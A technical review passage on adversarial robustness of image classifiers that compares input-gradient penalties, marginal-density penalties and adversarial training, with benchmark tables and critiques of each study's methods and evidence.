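Some of what is on the surface doesn't matter to the label, so Srinivas and colleagues divide each image with a mask $m(x)$, which is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest. The mask keeps as few pixels as possible while ensuring that the remainder, $x \odot (1 - m(x))$, is statistically independent of the label. They call the kept part, $x \odot m(x)$, the signal and the remainder the distractor. If dogs and cats appear in front of the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

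A second theorem states that the gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible, lie on the signal manifold. Changing a distractor pixel can't change the true probability of a label, so the gradient at that pixel is zero. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people when they follow the signal.

One experiment added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor and put noise on either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

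However, "signal" here means anything that predicts the label, even if it isn't part of what the label names. In Waterbirds, the water in the background helps predict the type of bird, so it is part of the signal. A network could therefore have perfectly aligned gradients and still rely on the background.

### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of a gradient penalty, adversarial training or randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over noisy copies of the image. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, then measured how the classifier's output changed when noise moved an image along the surface or off it.

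They also compared each classifier's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of an image $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, then $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$ estimates the gradient of the log-density of real images with added noise. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in a third network and agrees well with human judgement.

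All three training methods gave the same pattern:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the surface | Sensitivity along the surface | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | High | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned | Low | High | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Falls again |

Without robust training, networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. As robust training increased, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed almost constant. When sensitivity along the surface also began to fall, so did accuracy, as expected from the argument about the two parts of the penalty. On a version of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images, similarity to the diffusion model also rose and then fell.

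This is good evidence that moderately robust networks have gradients that point along the data. It is weaker evidence that their implicit densities fit the data, because the theory concerns the gradient of a class probability. Adding the same function to every logit changes the marginal density but not this gradient. Srinivas and colleagues also had no Bayes-optimal classifier to compare with, so they used the diffusion model's gradient as a substitute.

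*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier's gradients to guide image generation. It claims that these gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because adversarial training depends on them. This argument applies to the loss gradient, which the attack follows, but not to the logit gradients or the implicit density.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, give a different explanation that doesn't rely on density or a data surface. A decision boundary is the set of images where a network switches from one class to another, and the direction at right angles to it shows which change would flip the answer. If the boundary and the gradients vary smoothly, the gradient at an image nearly matches this direction at the closest boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the gradient and this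 direction was 59.96 for an ordinary ResNet50 and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. Part of the drop may only reflect smaller gradients, because the distance isn't adjusted for their length. This explanation is compatible with the one based on density, since a network that ignores off-surface changes should have boundaries that can only be crossed by moving along the surface.

### Do aligned gradients cause robustness?

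In the experiments on the three regimes, off-surface sensitivity, similarity to the diffusion model and accuracy all changed with the strength of robust training, so the link they show between alignment and robustness is correlational. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) provides some causal evidence, because training networks to have gradients that follow the edges in an image improved their robustness. For the fit of the density, the best causal evidence is the experiment in which Jiang and colleagues switched off parts of their method, and it shows no gain. None of these studies smoothed the marginal density while leaving the class probabilities alone, so they can't show that a smooth marginal density makes a network robust.

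Even a causal link between alignment and robustness might not extend to useful non-robust features. If the ripple in the fur predicts "dog", it is part of the signal, and the Bayes-optimal classifier would use it. On the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the noise in the weak features fills every direction, so there is no off-surface direction to ignore, and the most accurate classifier is extremely fragile. Off-manifold robustness therefore works best as an explanation of how training removes bugs, which respond to patterns that predict nothing. To stop using the ripple, a network also has to become less sensitive along the surface, and that kind of change reduced accuracy in these experiments.

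## How well does penalising input gradients work?

Penalising the size of the input gradient makes a network less sensitive in every direction, including those in which real images vary. The usual penalty is on the loss gradient, which doesn't change when the same function is added to every logit. The network therefore can't satisfy the penalty just by flattening its implicit density.

### From the worst-case loss to a penalty

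Adversarial training searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. If the change is small, the loss is nearly linear in it:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x)$$

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, an attacker can move each pixel by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others. The best choice is to raise the pixels where $g_i$ is positive and lower those where it is negative, which adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ for each pixel. The total is

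$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_1$, the $L_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute values. The attack that reaches this maximum is FGSM. Under an $L_2$ budget, the attacker moves the image straight along $g$, and the loss rises by $\epsilon\lVert g \rVert_2$ instead. In general, the rise is $\epsilon$ times what mathematicians call the dual norm of the gradient. An $L_\infty$ budget therefore calls for an $L_1$ penalty, and an $L_2$ budget for an $L_2$ penalty.

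The approximation underestimates the rise in loss for the two-pixel classifier from the section on density, which has logits $a \cdot x$ and $-a \cdot x$ with $a = (2, 4)$. Where the classes are equally probable, the loss gradient is $-a$, which has an $L_1$ norm of 6. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a rise of 0.6, but the true rise is 0.77, from 0.69 to 1.46.

Minimising the right-hand side of the formula replaces the attack with a penalty. Each training step works as follows:

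1. Run the batch of images forward through the network and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels to get $g$, keeping a record of this calculation.
3. Add up the absolute values of $g$, multiply by the penalty's weight and add the result to the loss.
4. Differentiate this total with respect to the parameters, which means going back through the calculation of $g$ as well as the forward pass.
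5. Update the parameters.

The fourth step involves second derivatives, because it depends on how the input gradient changes with the parameters. The software doesn't have to build the full matrix of second derivatives, so the extra computation is moderate. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba count five passes through the network per batch, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

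### Double backpropagation

Penalising input gradients is an older idea than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation", with a squared-error loss, to help networks do better on new data. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, credits them with showing that it can do this.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested the method as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They added the squared $L_2$ norm of the loss gradient to cross-entropy and trained small networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, an MNIST-like set of letters. For comparison, they trained other networks on a mix of ordinary images and FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3.

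The penalised networks generally did better than the adversarially trained ones against FGSM examples made for other networks at budgets above 0.3, though adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at smaller budgets. Examples made directly for the penalised networks were much more effective, and they also fooled all the other networks. Since attacks on features that many networks share tend to transfer, this suggests that attacking a penalised network meant altering such features, not just exploiting its bugs.

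Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a pilot study with 11 people to see whether the altered digits looked like the wrong answer. Each person saw 30 altered digits and typed the two most plausible labels for each. On MNIST, the attack changed a few pixels at a time until the network predicted a chosen wrong digit. On SVHN, the attack took repeated gradient-sign steps towards the chosen digit. In the table, a network's mistake counts as reasonable if the person found the chosen digit plausible or could not recognise any digit.

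| Training | MNIST: person chose the wrong digit | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: person chose the wrong digit | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The results are weak evidence that the penalty reduces reliance on non-robust features. If an attack has to make an image look something like a real 8 before the network labels it "8", it is probably changing robust features. But the differences in unreasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, and the study included no adversarially trained networks. The main accuracy tests also used single-step attacks, which are far weaker than AutoAttack.

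### Where the approximation fails

The penalty measures the loss only at the training image, but an attacker can move away from it. If the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards, the rise comes from the next term in the approximation:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. If its largest eigenvalue is 10, an attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 can raise the loss by 1.25 even though the penalty at this image is zero.

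High confidence causes a similar problem. Suppose the two-pixel classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.999. The $L_1$ norm of its loss gradient is then 0.012, so the formula predicts that an attack with a budget of 0.6 will raise the loss by 0.007. The attack actually raises it by 0.85 and changes the classifier's answer. Training could therefore lower the penalty on correctly classified images by enlarging the logits, without making the network any more robust, which is a form of gradient masking.

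Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and 0.25% of the images kept their correct label. The loss gradient on these images had an average $L_1$ norm of 0.030, compared with 3,021 on the images where PGD succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the tiny gradients did not protect those images.

In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, gradient masking made a rival defence based on distillation look robust. The distilled networks' loss gradients often rounded to zero, and when they did, FGSM left the image unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when the networks were tested on adversarial examples made for a different network.

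Training on FGSM examples relies on the same linear approximation as the gradient penalty, but it can leave a model vulnerable to PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a vision transformer on FGSM examples to compare with their penalty. At epoch 57, it was 52% accurate under FGSM but only 9.78% accurate under 100 steps of PGD. The penalty did not cause such a collapse.

### Looking further from the image

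One way to deal with curvature is to measure the loss at more than one point. A finite-difference penalty takes a short step of length $h$ along the direction $d$ of the gradient and compares the two losses:

$$\lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_2 \approx \frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}$$

The finite-difference estimate needs no second derivatives if training treats $d$ as fixed. The step can also cross an edge between the linear pieces of a ReLU network, which the derivative at a single point can't detect. But the result depends on the step length $h$. A very short step gives the same information as the gradient, while a long one may miss a sharp rise between its endpoints.

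A curvature penalty compares gradients instead of losses. It adds a term such as $\lVert \nabla_x L(x+hd) - \nabla_x L(x)\rVert_2^2$, which is large if the gradient changes quickly near the image. On its own, the penalty allows a steep slope if it is constant, so it works best with something that keeps the gradient small.

A local linearity penalty looks at how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

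$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\,\big|$$

Finding the maximum requires a search like PGD's. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes the method as a trade in which the penalty lets training use fewer PGD steps. A variant by Rocamora and others needs less computation. It picks two random points near the image and checks whether the loss changes linearly between them.

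*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) penalises the direction of the gradient, not its size. It trains the loss gradient to point along the image, treated as a vector, and does the same for the activations of later layers. A change at right angles to the image then can't affect the loss, to first order. For small networks on CIFAR-10, attacked with a version of PGD, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa report accuracy up to 15.2% higher than with adversarial training. They attacked only images that all the compared networks classified correctly.

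The argument has a gap, because an attacker doesn't have to move at right angles to the image. The direction "along the image" also depends on how the pixels are scaled. Moving in that direction brightens the whole image if pixels run from 0 to 1, but raises the contrast if they run from −1 to 1, the scale Lin and colleagues use.

The alignment also carries over poorly to new images. In a network trained with the penalty on the first layer only, the cosine similarity in that layer was 0.94 on training images and 0.47 on test images. At 0.47, the part of the gradient at right angles to the direction it is compared with is 88% as long as the whole gradient.

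### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Before 2024, gradient penalties hadn't come close to adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues changed this with a simple $L_1$ penalty on unaltered images. They used Swin-B, a vision transformer with about 88 million parameters, and trained it for 100 epochs from an ordinary pretrained version. Their loss was

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x)\rVert_1$$

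with $\epsilon = 4/255$. The network receives pixel values divided by their standard deviation, $\sigma = 0.225$, so a change of $\epsilon$ in the original image becomes $\epsilon/\sigma$ at its input. Dividing the whole loss by 0.8 shows that the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the first-order derivation suggests.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three $L_\infty$ budgets. Adversarial training used three PGD steps per batch at a budget of 4/255 and also started from a pretrained network.

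| Training | Ordinary accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

Penalising input gradients reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, took 63% as long per batch, and was slightly more accurate on ordinary images. The two methods were almost equally robust at the smallest attack budget, although adversarial training might have done better there if that budget had also been used in training. Against a 100-step PGD attack, the gap between the methods stayed below ten points at every budget up to 32/255.

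A stronger penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, raised robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered ordinary accuracy to about 76%. Applying the penalty to attacked images instead, for one extra epoch, raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy slightly, from 56.12% to 56.49%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy to 76.62%. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also obtained their best results against direct attacks on SVHN by combining a gradient penalty with adversarial training.

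An 18-layer ResNet gave similar results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. The penalised network was more accurate on ordinary images, at 77.74% compared with 69.81%.

### What the gradient norms say about the loss

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured published Swin-B networks. The average $L_1$ norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37.42 after adversarial training. Multiplying each norm by the perturbation budget gives a first-order estimate of how much an attack can raise the loss on average, but the result depends on the pixel scale, which the published table doesn't include.

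| Pixel scale | Ordinary Swin-B | Adversarially trained Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 61 | 0.59 |
| Divided by 0.225 | 271 | 2.6 |

On either scale, the estimated rise in loss is about 104 times larger for the ordinary network. For comparison, guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. The estimates for the ordinary network aren't realistic, because its gradient changes much too quickly for the loss to stay linear over the whole budget. The linear estimate is more accurate for the robust network but is probably still too low, since the researchers found in their own robust networks that the gradient grows as an attack moves the image.

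The average also hides large differences between images. In the adversarially trained network, the norm was 10.96 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 75.90 on those where it succeeded. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, the corresponding rises are 0.17 and 1.19.

### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked why their gradient penalty worked so much better than earlier ones that looked very similar. They suspected the activation function, the simple non-linear step between a network's layers, was the reason. Swin-B uses GeLU, which is smooth, whereas many older networks use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero.

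To test this, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with one of two smooth functions, GeLU or SiLU. The swap reduced accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained each network, including the one that kept its ReLUs. They then trained copies for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.

| Training | Activation | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
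| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU added about 23 points of robust accuracy under the gradient penalty, but only one point under adversarial training. In a ReLU network, a small parameter update can move an image from one linear region to another and change its gradient abruptly. The derivative used in training doesn't capture this jump. Adversarial training doesn't have this problem because it computes the loss at the altered image and doesn't have to differentiate a gradient.

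The ReLU network's poor ordinary accuracy shows that it failed to train properly at this penalty strength, which is a different problem from gradient masking. A weaker penalty might have kept more ordinary accuracy, but probably with less protection. Training also collapsed on smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes to the gradients.

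### Checking for gradient masking

A penalty that makes gradients small could easily defeat gradient-based attacks without making the network robust, a problem called gradient masking. Researchers therefore also attack such networks in ways that don't rely on their gradients. For example, to rule out masking, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds an attack that uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

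Another common check is whether attacks transferred from a different network reduce accuracy more than direct attacks do, which would suggest gradient masking. The table shows the accuracy of the Swin-B trained with the gradient penalty at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD examples made on the adversarially trained Swin-B | 63.59% |
| Direct PGD, 100 steps | 54% |
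| AutoAttack | 51.58% |

The attacks rank in the expected order, unlike for the joint model EB-JDAT. AutoAttack's gradient-free search tried 5,000 changes per image. Doubling the number of steps in the other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%, and adding attacks with other losses raised it by 0.08%. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

These checks make it unlikely that gradient masking explains more than a small part of the result. They don't rule out a stronger attack designed for this penalty, but the penalty is simple, and several of the attacks tested use a different loss from the one it flattens.

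### Why adversarial training still does better

The remaining gap seems to come from how the networks behave away from the training images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradient had the same average $L_2$ norm, 0.31, in the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B. The average largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was also nearly the same, at 0.79 in the penalised network and 0.75 in the adversarially trained one, compared with around a million in the ordinarily trained network.

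They then moved images step by step towards their attacked versions. In the penalised network, the gradient and curvature grew faster and the loss ended up higher than in the adversarially trained one. In the random-points test of linearity, the average error was $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ for the penalised network, $0.8 \times 10^{-5}$ for the adversarially trained one and $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ for the ordinary one. The penalty had therefore removed most of the curvature, even though it contains no curvature term, but it controlled the loss less well than adversarial training at the distances where attacks operate.

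On images they misclassified, the adversarially trained network mostly had large gradients, while many of the penalised network's gradients were small. The penalty applies to every training image, so part of its effect may be to flatten the loss around images that the network gets wrong anyway. This doesn't improve robust accuracy, which counts only correct answers.

### Steering gradients towards edges

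Robust networks have smaller gradients than ordinary ones, and their gradients are also distributed differently across the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of the logit gradient at each pixel and the strength of the image's edges there. It was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B, whose gradients were larger in flat regions, and 0.56 for both robust networks.

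To test whether this pattern could itself produce robustness, they replaced the gradient penalty with a term that depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. For each image, they picked a class at random, favouring those the network considered likely, and rewarded a high cosine similarity between that class's logit gradient and a map of the image's edges. The resulting Swin-B was 76.80% accurate on ordinary images and 35.02% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255, which is 62% of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training.

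This robust accuracy is surprisingly good for a method whose objective includes neither attacks nor the size of the gradient. The network could have partly satisfied the penalty by adding the same function to every logit, which would have left it as fragile as before, so the robust accuracy shows that training did more than this. But the experiment didn't hold the gradient's size fixed. Changing the gradients' direction may also have made them smaller, which could account for some of the improvement.

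Two variants failed. In the first, training couldn't align the loss gradient with the edges at all. In the second, which used the absolute value of the logit gradient, the heat maps followed the edges, but the sign of the gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. A heat map that ignores signs can therefore look just like a robust network's even though the network is easy to fool.

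### Comparison with other robust networks

Researchers usually compare defences through RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench*, it lists 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. The supplement to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives new measurements for seventeen of the ImageNet networks on a sample of 1,000 images. It leaves out several networks built on other networks' trained parameters, so it isn't a complete ranking. Four of the seventeen are useful comparisons:

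| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Mo and others (2022) | 88 million | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| XCiT-L12, Debenedetti and others (2022) | 104 million | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| Swin-B with the gradient penalty | 88 million | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S, Singh and others (2023) | 50 million | 75.0% | 53.6% |

With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 53.1% is consistent with the original 51.58%, and the difference between the last two networks means little. Seven of the seventeen networks did better than the penalised one under 100 steps of PGD.

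The penalty's results are therefore in the middle of this group. Larger networks do better. In tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an adversarially trained Swin-L reached 59.56% under AutoAttack, eight points above their penalised Swin-B. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, where the penalised ResNet reached 39.60% and Jiang and colleagues report 66.12% for EB-JDAT, although the two methods used different architectures and the higher figure still needs an independent check. No one has shown how well the penalty works on CIFAR-10 with a larger network.

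### Training without input gradients

Johnson and Rim asked in August 2026 whether a penalty needs input gradients at all. Their method uses the changes that the ReLUs make during an ordinary forward pass. Let $z_\ell$ be the numbers that enter the ReLUs at layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell)$ the numbers that come out. The difference between them, passed through all the later layers with their ReLUs left out, gives a shift in the logits:

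$$\phi_\ell = A_L \cdots A_{\ell+1}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell) - z_\ell\big)$$

Each $A$ stands for the weighted sums in one layer. Training multiplies every $\phi_\ell$ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the results to the logits and penalises the network if the class probabilities change. This discourages the network from amplifying the changes its ReLUs make. The method still uses backpropagation to update the parameters, but never differentiates with respect to the pixels.

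Running the same calculation backwards gives a few directions in pixel space that should matter to an attacker. An ordinary MNIST network had seven, out of 784 dimensions. At one limit on perturbation size, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each attack that lay in these seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part in seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

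All their experiments used MNIST. The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with budgets given as fractions of each image's $L_2$ norm. That norm averages about 9.2, so a budget of 0.02 corresponds to a distance of about 0.18.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Johnson and Rim | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
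| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches three-step adversarial training at budgets up to 0.02. But at that budget even the undefended network is within 0.4 points of the best result, so it is hard to tell good defences from poor ones. The results at larger budgets are more informative, and there the method clearly helps, but adversarial training helps more. Transferred attacks did less damage than direct ones, which is evidence against gradient masking.

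The method took 12.7 seconds per epoch, about 2.4 times the estimated time for ordinary training on the same network. Adversarial training with 40 PGD steps took 110.5 seconds. The gradient penalty on Swin-B took about 2.5 times as long per batch as ordinary training, so avoiding input gradients may save little time compared with penalising them. Johnson and Rim did not test these two methods side by side.

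## What does smoothing the marginal density add?

Yang and colleagues penalise the gradient of the log marginal density, $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)$, rather than the loss gradient used by most of the penalties in the last section. They argue that this suppresses non-robust features that a penalty on a single logit misses. The marginal gradient is the logit gradient of the correct class plus the loss gradient, by the earlier formula for the loss gradient. When a network classifies an image correctly and very confidently, the loss gradient is close to zero, so penalising the marginal density has almost the same effect as penalising the correct logit. Apart from differences in tuning, any advantage of the marginal penalty over the logit penalty must therefore come from images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about.

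### Computing the penalty without overflow

Training minimises the usual loss plus the size of the marginal gradient:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\left\lVert \frac{\sum_j \nabla_x e^{z_j}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \right\rVert_p$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $p$ selects the norm, which is $L_2$ in the comparisons below.

Calculating the fraction as written soon fails. Computers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can't exceed about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and $e^{89}$ is larger than that. If two logits are 100 and 98, both exponentials overflow, even though the value of the fraction would be within range. If both are −110, the exponentials round to zero and the computer divides zero by zero. When Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-34s this way, the gradient norm overflowed as training went on.

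Their solution relies on log-softmax, the logarithm of a class probability. It equals the logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials, so for any class $i$,

$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j} = z_i - \log p_i$$

A logit minus its log-softmax is the same for every class. For the dog photograph with logits of 2 and 0, it is 2 + 0.13 for the dog class and 0 + 2.13 for the cat class, so both equal 2.13. Software avoids overflow when computing log-softmax by first subtracting the largest logit from every logit, which turns 100 and 98 into 0 and −2. Training can therefore pick a class at random and differentiate its logit minus its log-softmax.

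A "stable" version of the method differentiates the two terms separately and then subtracts, which takes two backward passes. A "stable and efficient" version subtracts first and needs only one. The two versions are equally accurate because the derivative of a difference is exactly the difference of the derivatives, although Yang and colleagues call subtracting first an approximation and support it with a Taylor series.

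They also claim that their method takes the same time however many classes there are, because it doesn't search for a maximum. But log-softmax still has to add up one exponential per class. This hardly matters in practice, because the sum takes very little compute compared with a backward pass through the network.

All the versions compute the same quantity, so any differences between their results must come from rounding, random variation between training runs or other changes in the set-up. The size of these differences gives a rough idea of how far to trust the comparisons below, which have no error bars.

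### Results on BlockMNIST

The main test of feature leakage used small networks with two hidden layers, trained on BlockMNIST for 80 epochs. The attacks were 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.3 in each norm.

| Training | Leakage | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ | Robust accuracy, $L_\infty$ | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 73.57% | 0.00% | 99.12% |
| Logit-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 83.46% | 21.14% | 94.56% |
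| Marginal penalty | 2.259 | 85.41% | 29.36% | 93.05% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 2.313 | 92.75% | 28.05% | 98.97% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 3.324 | 87.48% | 0.00% | 99.02% |
| Hessian penalty | 4.258 | 80.06% | 0.00% | 98.48% |

The marginal penalty reduced leakage by 38%, compared with 5% for the logit-gradient penalty, but it raised the network's error rate on digits from 0.9% to 7%, a large increase for such an easy task. PGD adversarial training reduced leakage by 37% and kept nearly all of the ordinary accuracy.

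The figures in the table come from the direct calculation, which was apparently usable on this small network. The efficient version gave a leakage of 2.483, an $L_2$ robust accuracy of 84.36% and an ordinary accuracy of 94.22%. It was about as accurate as the logit-gradient penalty on both ordinary and attacked images, and its leakage was still much lower.

The attack may have been too weak to measure robustness. Yang and colleagues give a step size of 0.01, so 20 steps can move a pixel by at most 0.2 from its starting value. If the attack starts from the original image, it can't use its full $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. They also don't state the budget used for adversarial training, so the 1.3-point lead over it under $L_\infty$ attack is weak evidence of which method is better.

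Their explanation for the difference between FGSM and PGD training is also doubtful. They argue that FGSM training resembles the logit-gradient penalty because it depends on one class, and that PGD weakens this dependence by starting from a random point. But both attacks normally follow the loss gradient, which involves every class. The known weakness of single-step training such as FGSM is a simpler explanation, and it fits the FGSM-trained network's 0% accuracy under PGD.

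In another test, they varied the norm from $p = 1.2$ to $p = 2.8$ and kept $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 0.2. Smaller values of $p$ gave less leakage, and larger ones gave higher ordinary and robust accuracy. They attribute the lower leakage to sparser gradients, but changing $p$ also changes the penalty's strength. A gradient with 1,000 entries of 0.01 has a norm of 3.16 at $p = 1.2$ and 0.12 at $p = 2.8$, so for the same $\lambda$ the penalty is about 27 times larger at $p = 1.2$.

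### Mixed results on larger networks

The advantage was smaller and less consistent on two larger architectures, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The table gives the results on BlockMNIST, again with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network and training | Leakage | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, ordinary | 3.418 | 79.54% | 99.18% |
| VGG11, logit-gradient penalty | 3.792 | 84.72% | 97.35% |
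| VGG11, marginal penalty, stable | 2.878 | 84.75% | 96.63% |
| VGG11, marginal penalty, efficient | 2.899 | 87.79% | 97.74% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 4.113 | 39.46% | 99.48% |
| ResNet-18, logit-gradient penalty | 3.969 | 89.69% | 97.94% |
| ResNet-18, marginal penalty, stable | 3.057 | 89.93% | 99.16% |
| ResNet-18, marginal penalty, efficient | 3.408 | 86.67% | 96.29% |

The marginal penalty gave the lowest leakage on both architectures, but it didn't consistently give better robust accuracy than the logit-gradient penalty. On ResNet-18, the efficient version of the marginal penalty did worse than the logit-gradient penalty on both accuracy measures.

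Yang and colleagues blame part of the weaker performance on batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-18 that rescales each activation using its average and spread over the current batch of images. During training, changing one image therefore slightly changes the logits of the others, and a gradient calculated for the whole batch mixes these effects. This concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to the logit-gradient penalty. Yang and colleagues also suggest that handling the numerical problems better might help the method work on large networks.

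The two versions of the marginal penalty are mathematically identical, but their results on ResNet-18 differ by 0.35 in leakage, 3.3 points in robust accuracy and 2.9 points in ordinary accuracy. Gaps of this size between two different methods could therefore easily be due to chance. The difference in leakage between the marginal and logit-gradient penalties is larger than 0.35 on every architecture, so it is the most reliable of the BlockMNIST results.

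### Results on photographs

On CIFAR-100, the marginal penalty improved robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s and attacked them with 20-step PGD.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | $L_\infty$ 1/255 | $L_\infty$ 2/255 | $L_\infty$ 3/255 | $L_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.62% | 29.06% | 11.13% | 4.35% | 4.92% |
| Score matching | 56.66% | 30.05% | 12.85% | 4.85% | 5.29% |
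| Logit-gradient penalty | 57.94% | 30.95% | 13.49% | 5.16% | 5.70% |
| Marginal penalty | 58.62% | 41.10% | 26.02% | 13.38% | 15.19% |

A gain of 15 points at 2/255 is much too large to be random variation of the kind seen on BlockMNIST. But the budgets tested are small. Robust accuracy is down to 13% at 3/255, and the usual benchmark for CIFAR-100 allows 8/255. The networks were also fairly inaccurate to begin with. The 18-layer ResNet that Srinivas and Fleuret trained normally on the same dataset reached 78.01%, so the marginal penalty might help less, or reduce accuracy more, in a better-trained network.

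Small budgets also make it harder to tell which weaknesses the penalty removed. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Crawford and colleagues, many attacks that succeeded at such budgets exploited bugs specific to one network. If CIFAR-100 networks behave similarly, some of the gain may come from removing these bugs rather than from reducing reliance on patterns that predict the label.

On three other datasets, Yang and colleagues also used AutoAttack and compared their penalty with score matching.

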